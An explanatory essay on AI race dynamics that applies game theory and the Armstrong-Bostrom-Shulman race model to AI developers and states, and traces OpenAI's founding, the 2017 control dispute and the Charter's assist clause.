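# Why AI developers and governments fail to coordinate on safety

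## What a coordination failure is, and how to tell one from insincerity

A coordination failure is an outcome that every actor likes less than another they could reach by acting together. Overfishing is the usual example. Each boat gains by catching more, but they all lose when the stock collapses. Writers on AI policy apply the idea to the race to build very capable AI systems. Many of the people leading that race have said for years that it is dangerous, and most of them have kept racing. A coordination failure would explain this, but so would insincerity, since a company that never wanted to slow down would act in much the same way and might well say the same things.

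The main actors are the developers, also called labs, which are the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known in the West, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among their Chinese rivals. Each depends on research staff, who can leave for a competitor, and on investors, who expect a return. The sums invested now matter well outside the industry. In the summer of 2026 Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, put the share of the stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40 percent. Governments fund, buy and regulate AI, and the US and Chinese governments each watch what the other country's companies can do.

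Most developers say their long-term goal is some version of powerful AI that is safe and widely beneficial. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists concrete ways to act on that goal: safety tests during development, a study of social effects before release, and a willingness to delay a system or abandon a project that misses a high bar for safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, thought that many companies would prefer to take less risk than competition pushes them to take. Everything on their list takes time, and a developer that takes that time during a race may fall behind.

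### One table and three games

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each pace or race. Pacing means slowing capability work enough for safety work to keep up. Racing means building as fast as possible while safety work gets cut or falls behind. The numbers below show how much each developer likes each outcome, counting everything it cares about, from profit to the good of the world. A's number comes first.

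| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tried out on two colleagues in 1950. Joint racing is also an equilibrium, because neither developer gains by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A therefore has the same reason to race even if it fully trusts B to pace.

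Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these same numbers for two rival states racing towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain). They stress that only the order of the numbers matters, and changing that order would change which game the states are playing.

If the lone racer's payoff drops from 4 to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. If B paces, A now does better by pacing too (3 against 2), and if B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0). The game has two equilibria, joint pacing and joint racing. Both players prefer joint pacing, but doubt about each other can keep them from it. In *The Stag Hunt* (2003), the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes the game as a tension between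 risk and mutual benefit that raises a question of trust.

If the lone racer's payoff returns to 4 and the payoff for joint racing falls from 1 to −5, the game becomes chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If B races, A does better to hold back and get 0. If B holds back, A does better to race and get 4. In each stable outcome, one developer races and the other holds back.

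Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pace. In all three games, pacing is worth 3*p* to A. Racing is worth 3*p* + 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, *p* + 1 in the stag hunt and 9*p* − 5 in chicken, which gives the thresholds in the table.

| Game | Change to the first table | A does better to pace when | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | None | Never | Enforcement |
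| Stag hunt | A lone racer gets 2 | *p* is above 1/2 | Assurance |
| Chicken | Joint racing gives −5 | *p* is below 5/6 | A credible first move |

Enforcement means changing the payoffs. A penalty of 2 on any developer that races turns the 4 into 2 and the 1 into −1, so pacing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. With these numbers, any penalty above 1 is enough. Assurance means evidence that the other side will pace, and in a stag hunt it can work without any penalty. In chicken the same evidence backfires, because a developer more than five-sixths sure that its rival will hold back has a reason to race. Askell and colleagues note that in games of this kind more trust lowers the incentive to cooperate. A credible first move settles a game of chicken, because a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other no better option than to swerve. This avoids the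 crash but rewards whoever commits to racing first, and if both commit at the same moment they get the −5.

The most common proposal is that one developer should stop and set an example. Whether that would work depends largely on which game the developers are playing. In a stag hunt, a visible and reliable halt leads the rival to stop too, but in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, it lets the rival get the highest payoff, 4, by continuing.

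Axios called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", which is how it is usually described. Dasdan (2025), in a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, also finds that racing is the dominant strategy in AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree that racing dominates. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing, revise its payoffs, and arrive at a stag hunt. They argue that joint racing is worth less than its advocates think, because speed raises several separate risks of catastrophe. Winning alone is also worth less, because a small lead may not bring a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate everyone else) and because rivals can steal or sabotage the leading system. Joint restraint is worth more, because cooperation has benefits of its own.

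Those revisions all rest on arguments rather than measurements. A footnote sets aside the possibility that human extinction is much worse than a rival's victory, which could lead to a different conclusion. Someone who believes extinction is much worse, and who also thinks they would gain by being the only one to race, is describing a game of chicken.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic attempt to sort AI risks by game, suggests that the ambiguity is normal. It classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But when a language model matched 604 strategic risks to six standard games for the paper, each risk fitted three games on average. The matching was deliberately inclusive and the model worked from short descriptions, so the average shows how easily one description can fit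 several games, not which game developers actually face. That depends mostly on how much a lone racer would gain and how bad a joint race would be for the racers themselves, and nobody has measured either.

### Costs that fall on other people

The numbers in the tables include only what the developers care about, so they can leave out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the deal. Askell and colleagues give the example of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles recalled in 2018 for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. Much of the harm that AI could do would also fall on outsiders. A failure in a critical system could hurt a large part of the public, and some harms would fall on future generations, who cannot sue. If a disaster would cost more than a company could ever pay, the company has no reason to count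 the excess, at least to the extent that it cares only about money.

An externality is a coordination failure only if the parties causing it also end up worse off. Companies that dump waste in a river may be content with the result. Companies in a price war all end up worse off than if they had kept prices up, though their customers benefit. Askell and colleagues therefore count a race as a collective action problem for the developers only if its outcome is bad for them as well as for the public. Developers in a coordination failure have a reason to welcome a common rule that limits all of them at once, while developers that merely push harm onto others have a reason to oppose one.

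Companies in other industries, such as drug makers, also gain from getting to market first, but they do not all skimp on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability law and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Those industries already have the penalty in the first table.

### Promises that it pays to break

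If both developers prefer a payoff of 3 each to 1 each, they could agree to pace. But as long as B keeps the agreement, A can still raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking it, and B knows this. A commitment problem is the inability to make a promise that others can rely on, because the one making it will later gain by breaking it. The problem can arise even when the promise is sincere. A's managers may fully intend to keep the agreement when they sign it and still be tempted to break it later, perhaps after investors have replaced half of them.

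One way around this is a conditional pledge, a promise of restraint that holds only if rivals act in a stated way. "We will pace as long as you do" limits how long a developer can be left pacing alone with a payoff of 0, and it gives the rival something to lose by cheating. But the pledge works only if each side can see what the other is doing. This requires verification, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as methods that provide information about whether an actor complies with agreed obligations. They distinguish it from enforcement, which makes a breach less advantageous. In a stag hunt, verification may be enough, since the obstacle is doubt about what the other side will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, detected cheating must also lead to a penalty or the rival's return to racing, and a cheat gains more the longer detection takes.

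Verifying AI development has its own difficulties, such as the risk that inspectors learn commercial or military secrets. Training frontier models may continue to require large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor, but better algorithms could reduce the hardware a violator needs. The agreement must also be specific enough for violations to be identified. A promise to "develop responsibly" is too vague for a rival to show that anyone has broken it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their own simple division between cooperating and defecting has this weakness.

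### What racing reveals

Outsiders can't observe a company's intentions directly, so they look at its conduct. If a developer prioritizes capability when it allocates computing power, assigns its best people and sets release dates, an observer may infer that capability is its revealed priority. An actor's revealed priorities are the ranking of goals implied by what it does rather than what it says. Economists use a related but stricter concept, revealed preference. The game theorist Ken Binmore applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, treating a player's payoffs as a record of what the player would choose.

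Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, objects that players in a game never choose among all the outcomes, because one picks the row and the other picks the column. If they could choose directly between joint restraint and joint defection, they would choose restraint. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, also denies that behaviour can define preferences. Each player in the dilemma prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates, but cannot express that preference through its own moves.

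A lab that races in a prisoner's dilemma therefore shows only that it preferred racing to holding back, given what it expected its rivals to do. This does not show that it prefers a race to joint restraint, because it could not choose joint restraint on its own.

The prisoner's dilemma table can represent insincerity if the payoff for joint racing rises from 1 to 3.5 and the other numbers stay the same. Each developer still races whatever the other does, but both now prefer racing together to pacing together. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. The developers have what they want, so this isn't a coordination failure, and a developer that blames competitive pressure is making an excuse. Developers race in both games, so their behaviour looks the same from outside.

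The two may differ only in the estimated danger. In the game that underlies *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round has the Deadlock ordering, and over a whole race two unsafe players would earn about 15 percent more than two safe ones if nothing went wrong. If unsafe play also builds up a risk of disaster, joint safety becomes the better outcome once that risk passes roughly 13 percent. Two executives with the same values would be playing different games if one put the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent.

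Better evidence of what a developer wants comes from how it acts when joint restraint is possible or when no rival is close behind. The relevant signs are whether it spends money or political capital supporting a rule that would bind everyone, whether it accepts inspection, and whether it takes safety measures that would barely slow it down. These signs are not conclusive. A company that opposes a bill may argue, sometimes rightly, that the bill would not reach foreign rivals or that badly designed regulation can increase risk. A company can also safely endorse a rule it does not want if it expects the rule to fail.

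### Three explanations and what each predicts

On the most charitable account, developers prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but they race because pacing alone would leave them with a payoff of 0. Such a developer should slow down when its rivals verifiably do. It should also become more careful as its lead grows, since it then has less reason to trade safety for speed.

Another account is that developers believe their own lead makes the world safer. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones. A related argument is that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so slowing the development of those models would slow safety research too. A developer that reasons this way sees no conflict between racing and making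 the world safer. It would likely oppose any restraint that would make it lose the lead, even joint restraint, and favour restraint aimed at its rivals. Once clearly ahead, it would likely give up some of its lead to work on safety.

In the remaining account, founders, safety researchers, product managers and investors would each fill in the table differently, so a developer can't be treated as a single player with one number per outcome. What the company does depends on who prevails, and its goal can lose out to other goals inside the organisation while the official wording stays the same. Askell and colleagues were fairly hopeful about people inside companies, because they thought motives other than profit would generally favour responsible development. They also warned that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling.

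| Explanation | Observation in its favour | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped by rivals | The developer slows when rivals verifiably slow, and works for a common rule at some cost to itself | It rejects a workable rule that would bind all its serious rivals |
| Believes its own lead is safer | It spends a clear lead on safety, and seeks limits on rivals it considers worse | It holds a clear lead and gives up none of it |
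| The goal gives way inside | Safety promises lapse when no rival is pressing, and the staff who object lose influence or leave | Costly safety decisions stand although investors or product teams object |

Some of these observations will be hard to get. A developer can nearly always claim that its lead is too small to let it slow down. If it breaks an internal promise, such as one to reserve computing power for safety research, it may have changed its mind or may be reacting to a rival's latest release. Timing helps a little to tell these apart, since the release is a weak explanation if the developer broke the promise first.

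The explanations can also be true of different actors at the same time, and one can produce another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an actor that races persuades its opponents that they must race too. A single developer convinced that its own lead is safest could therefore push competitors who were willing to pace into racing.

It is hardest to distinguish founders who were never sincere about safety from founders who were sincere at first but later gave in to pressure. Both behave the same way later on, so the evidence has to come from what they gave up for safety early on, before there was much money to be made by ignoring it.

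## The first formal model of an AI race, 2013–2016

Economists had been modelling races, usually patent races, for decades before anyone modelled an AI race. In a patent race, several firms work on the same invention, and the first to finish takes most or all of the reward. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm decides only how much to invest. Investing more makes an early finish more likely but doesn't guarantee it. As more firms enter, each spends less, but the first invention still arrives sooner. The firms also spend more in total than is best for society, because they duplicate each other's work.

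In Loury's race nobody is ever ahead, because past research does not improve a firm's current chance of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) let firms build up experience. If both firms would lose money by racing to the end, a tiny head start can make the follower quit at once, because it can work out that it would be the one to quit later. If the follower can jump ahead, either through a breakthrough or because the leader sees its rival's progress only after a delay, firms that are nearly level compete hard and a firm that falls far behind gives up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. A later laboratory test, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, gave the theory only limited support. Leaders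 did not invest more than followers who were still within reach.

In older models of patent races, the loser loses only the money it spent. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) that research in these models never creates a risk of disaster for everyone. A firm that drops out can therefore ignore how carefully the winner works. If the technology could cause a catastrophe, the loser has a stake in the winner's caution, because the winner's haste endangers everyone.

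### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added a shared disaster to the race model. It first appeared as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, and then in a journal in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI, which the paper assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

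A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that loses to a winner with safety *s* therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. The model excludes enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

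Suppose there are two teams, a leader with safety *s*₁ and a laggard with safety *s*₂, and each knows both teams' capabilities. The laggard expects a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*₁ if it loses and *s*₂ if it wins. It is therefore willing to cut its safety to get ahead, but only down to *s*₂ = (1 − *e*)*s*₁, since below that level it would rather lose.

To overtake the leader, the laggard has to make up the gap in capability, so its safety must be below *s*₁ − gap. The leader is secure if that is lower than the laggard will go:

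*s*₁ − gap ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*₁, which simplifies to *s*₁ ≤ gap/*e*.

The leader gains nothing from being less safe than it has to be, so it sets its safety level at gap/*e*, capped at 1. A gap of 0.2 gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

In the first two rows the teams' scores are equal, so the solution depends on the leader winning ties. Armstrong and colleagues give the same value for the leader, gap/*e* capped at 1, and the same reason for it, which is that the laggard no longer gains enough from winning to justify the extra risk. They don't write out the laggard's choice. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager derived both choices as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), and their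 formulas match the ones above.

The middle row shows a coordination failure. The leader expects 0.4 and the laggard 0.2, but if both chose complete safety, the leader would still win and they would expect 1 and 0.5. Complete safety is unstable because the laggard could then win with a safety level just under 0.8, which is worth more to it than 0.5. The leader cuts safety only because the laggard would otherwise overtake it, so a rule holding just the laggard to complete safety would be enough to keep both completely safe.

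At an enmity of 1, the laggard expects a payoff of 0 whether the race is safe or not, so once it knows it is behind, it has nothing to gain from an agreement. Before either team knows who is ahead, both would do better with an agreement, because each has an even chance of being ahead.

### Enmity and the number of teams

The overall risk depends on how far apart the teams are likely to be in capability. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is close to 0, the outcome depends almost entirely on who skimps most, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions. A higher μ lowers the risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change μ much, because it depends mainly on the technology, but they suggest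 steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

Less enmity also always means less risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about states rather than companies, identify two sources of enmity. The contestants may already be rivals, or the technology may give the winner so much power that losing would be dangerous no matter who won. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany.

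Enmity depends partly on what developers believe about each other. A developer convinced that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe has an *e* close to 1, and in the model it will take large risks to prevent that victory. So the same race can involve both the belief that one's own lead is safer and the complaint of being trapped by rivals. If each side comes to believe that the other must not win, the safety level in the example falls from 1 to 0.2, even though the technology hasn't changed.

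Armstrong and colleagues propose reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to study a more specific remedy, in which every developer pledges to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. The losers then share in the winner's success, which lowers the effective enmity. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the winner gives 60 percent of the prize to causes that every team values as highly as winning. Effective enmity drops to 0.2, so a leader with a gap of 0.2 now chooses complete safety. The pledge would take effect only once every competitor had signed. The commitment problem is also acute, since a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

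More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 1 and capabilities known to everyone, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety then, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues still prefer mergers, because splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations and only if the new teams forgot what they knew about each other.

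### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three conditions. In the first, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, each team knows every team's capability. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
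|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In this table, ignorance is never worse than knowledge and is usually much better. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning against one rival. If it cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and each such win is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the cut also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(2*e*), or μ/(*ne*) with *n* teams, and once this value reaches 1, nobody cuts safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance of one's own capability was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard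 AI would be or which approach would lead to it.

A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, and faces one rival chooses a safety of *c*/(1 + *e*), again with a limit of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. Two teams with a capability of 2 each and an enmity of 1 would both choose complete safety. If they could see each other's capability, they would find no gap, and both would drop their safety to zero. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2 and the same enmity, seeing the gap would have the opposite effect on the stronger team, raising its safety from 0.6 to complete safety.

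Information therefore helps when it reveals a wide gap and hurts when it reveals a close race. Which effect is larger depends on μ and *e*. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls with the square of μ. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the teams are close, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to μ, so openness becomes relatively worse as μ grows. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, however, it is safer for the teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more the teams know is stronger than its results support.

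Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity and μ are both low, and keeping it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Their model has no agreement for teams to monitor, so a team can use information only to race better. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

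Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so the state with the higher score does not always win. They control the role of luck with a parameter called decisiveness. With a decisiveness of 1, a state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time. With a decisiveness of 10, it wins 88 percent of the time, and as decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes the original one. When states know only their own capabilities, stronger states still choose more safety than weaker ones. Without luck, their formula reduces to the same *c*/(1 + *e*). The risk under private information rises with decisiveness, because each cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning by more.

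Luck also affects whether secrecy or openness is safer. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is riskier than secrecy above a decisiveness of about 6 and safer below it. When a small lead decides the race, states that can see they are nearly level have the most to gain from cutting corners. They restore safety quickly as luck matters more, while a state that knows only that it is weak changes its behaviour much less. The effect is not large, though. At the same enmity and μ, the original formulas, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49 percent with either secrecy or openness.

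They take this to mean that openness is best early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and more dangerous near the end. They also warn that hype can increase the risk, because competitors who believe success is close and predictable have more reason to skimp on safety.

Their historical examples are less convincing. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built more missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the United States took risks because it wrongly thought it was behind, and argue that credible information might have prevented the race. But the United States kept building after it discovered its lead, and had more than 1,000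 missiles by 1965. They also mention in a note that the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In their model, however, a contestant that finds itself far ahead becomes more careful. These cases look more like programmes that continued after their original reason had gone, which no model with one decision-maker per team can represent.

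### What happens when the assumptions change

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues justify the equilibrium by describing teams that gradually lower their safety in response to one another, but they calculate only the end point. A team cannot raise its safety again when a rival does, or punish a rival that cheats. It also cannot invest more or drop out, unlike firms in patent races. Later work, including *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studies races with some of these features.

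Restraint can be easier in models where rivals act over time and can trade with each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, and finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides lose by ending it. The laggard in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot offer such a trade.

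Assuming a single winner leaves out any damage the losers might do along the way. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety account for up to half of the total, as it might if both sides ran dangerous tests, the risk rises under all three information conditions. Each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and the loser, which tends to be the weaker and more reckless side, adds to the danger. If several developers sold similar systems at the same time, they would lose less by coming second, which would lower enmity, but more systems could fail.

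In the model, all safety work slows a team down. A commenter on *ai arms race*, a page on the forum LessWrong that presents the paper, objected that developers need some kinds of safety just to make a system work in the real world. If half of all safety work helps development enough to make up for the time it takes, each unit of safety slows a team by only half a unit, and the leader's safety doubles to gap/(0.5*e*), where *e* is enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it rises from 0.4 to 0.8. This change makes the race less dangerous but doesn't remove the problem, because teams are most likely to cut the precautions that a customer would never notice.

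The assumption that all the teams agree on the risk may matter most. Everyone in the model knows that a safety of 0.4 means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the laggard thinks every disaster is half as likely as it is. It then believes that winning with no precautions gives an even chance of success, and at an enmity of 0.5 it would rather take that chance than lose to even a perfectly safe leader. The leader can no longer count on the laggard stopping at 0.2, so it has to reduce its own safety from 0.4 to 0.2. The true chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent, even though the leader estimates the danger correctly.

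## Companies founded to make the race safer, 2014–2021

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up whose founders wanted to build general AI. Some of the strongest researchers in the field now worked for one of the world's richest companies, which worried people who already thought the technology was dangerous. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

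The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which a user of the forum LessWrong compiled from court documents in Musk's lawsuit and from OpenAI's blog posts. Both parties had reason to release the messages that helped them, so the record may be one-sided. But Musk and Altman wrote the early emails years before they fell out, so those emails are better evidence of what the two men believed than anything they said in court.

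Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. By November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release a technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped the group would enter the field as a neutral party and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company.

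OpenAI launched in December 2015. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), Musk pledged $1 billion in donations. He had told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

OpenAI competed with DeepMind from the first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had hired, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". He dreaded a DeepMind victory because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1, the level at which teams take the largest risks to avoid losing.

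OpenAI's early staff gave up higher pay to work there. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab, while OpenAI's founding team earned $275,000 plus a small share in Y Combinator's companies. This is some evidence that the concern about safety was sincere, at least among the researchers.

### When a careful newcomer adds to the danger

Altman's argument rests on the beliefs that somebody will build the technology and that his own group would build it more safely. Even if both are true, a new company also affects how everyone else behaves.

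Suppose one company is already building AGI and two founders are each thinking of starting another. Each founder puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent if their own company builds it first and 30 percent if any other company does. Each company is equally likely to win. Each new company adds 5 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, because they all hurry more. With these invented numbers, each founder would estimate the overall risk as follows:

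| | The other founder stays out | The other founder enters |
|---|---|---|
| This founder stays out | 30% | 35% |
| This founder enters | 25% | 33% |

The two founders are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both are trying to prevent a disaster. Each puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent if they win the race and 30 percent if the existing company wins. A founder who enters alone has an even chance of winning, so the risk averages 20 percent, and the extra hurry raises it to 25. That is lower than the 30 percent risk of staying out. Entering is still better if the other founder does too. So both enter, and by their own estimates this raises the risk from 30 to 33 percent.

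Entering is a sound choice for a single founder if the chance of winning, multiplied by how much safer the founder's company is than the existing one, exceeds the risk added by the extra hurry. In this example, a one-in-two chance of winning multiplied by 20 points of safety gives 10 points, which exceeds the 5 points of added risk. A founder who is actually only 8 points safer would make things worse by entering, because half of 8 is only 4, and founders are poor judges of how careful they are compared with their rivals.

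Trust between the founders would also change the result. If each thought the other's company was as safe as their own, the second founder would stay out, because a second new company would raise the risk from 25 percent to about 27 percent. The two could then work together. OpenAI's founders tried working together, but within two years they were arguing about which of them the others could trust.

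### The 2017 dispute over control

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, estimated that AGI would eventually take less than $10 billion in hardware. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". A nonprofit would struggle to raise that much money. The same month Musk forwarded a news article about China's plans for AI, calling it "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and proposed adding a for-profit company in 2018 and later turning the whole effort into a government project.

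Musk wanted a majority of the new company's shares and initial control of it, which he said would soon diminish. In September Sutskever and Brockman objected. They reminded Musk of his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and for the same reason they did not want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their own decisions.

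Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, both sides had agreed on a for-profit structure, and the talks ended because the others refused to give him full control.

The exchange is early evidence for two of the explanations of why developers race. All four men believed the outcome depended on who was in charge, and each was more willing to trust himself than the others. Before OpenAI had a product or an investor, two of its founders had also noticed that money was affecting their judgement.

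By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, agreed, adding that a lab too small to compete might make things worse by publishing research that Google could copy for free. He also warned that investors might push a for-profit OpenAI in the wrong directions. Brockman still wanted OpenAI to try to remain a nonprofit. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. He also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", so the commitment helped with recruiting too. Musk left OpenAI's board in February.

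### A promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

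A promise to help the leader instead of overtaking it could do a lot of good if rivals believed it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts safety only because the laggard would otherwise overtake it. If the laggard were certain to help, the leader could be completely safe.

But a rival in the lead could not have relied on OpenAI's promise to help it. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI's own leadership would decide whether the rival was careful enough, how close it was to AGI and whether it was ahead. A developer founded on the belief that it would be the most careful, as OpenAI was, will seldom conclude that a rival deserves its help. The promise also does not cover a near tie, when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest.

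The trigger is also vague, because OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and people can disagree for years about whether a system meets that description. Willison, a software developer who has followed OpenAI's documents, notes that the company later signed an agreement with Microsoft that also depended on knowing when it had reached AGI. The two-year test is only a "typical" condition. OpenAI planned to work out the specifics case by case with the project it would be helping, so that project would also have to agree.

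OpenAI has never announced that the condition was met. The most obvious candidate for its help is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with safety as its stated purpose. The two companies have become close competitors. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. The promise concerns the approach of AGI, so the deal did not test it, but OpenAI did not treat Anthropic as a project it might soon have to assist.

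OpenAI's promise has also become much harder to keep, which is a typical commitment problem. In 2018, keeping it would have meant giving up a research programme. By 2026, it would have meant telling investors in a company worth $852 billion that the company was going to help a competitor.

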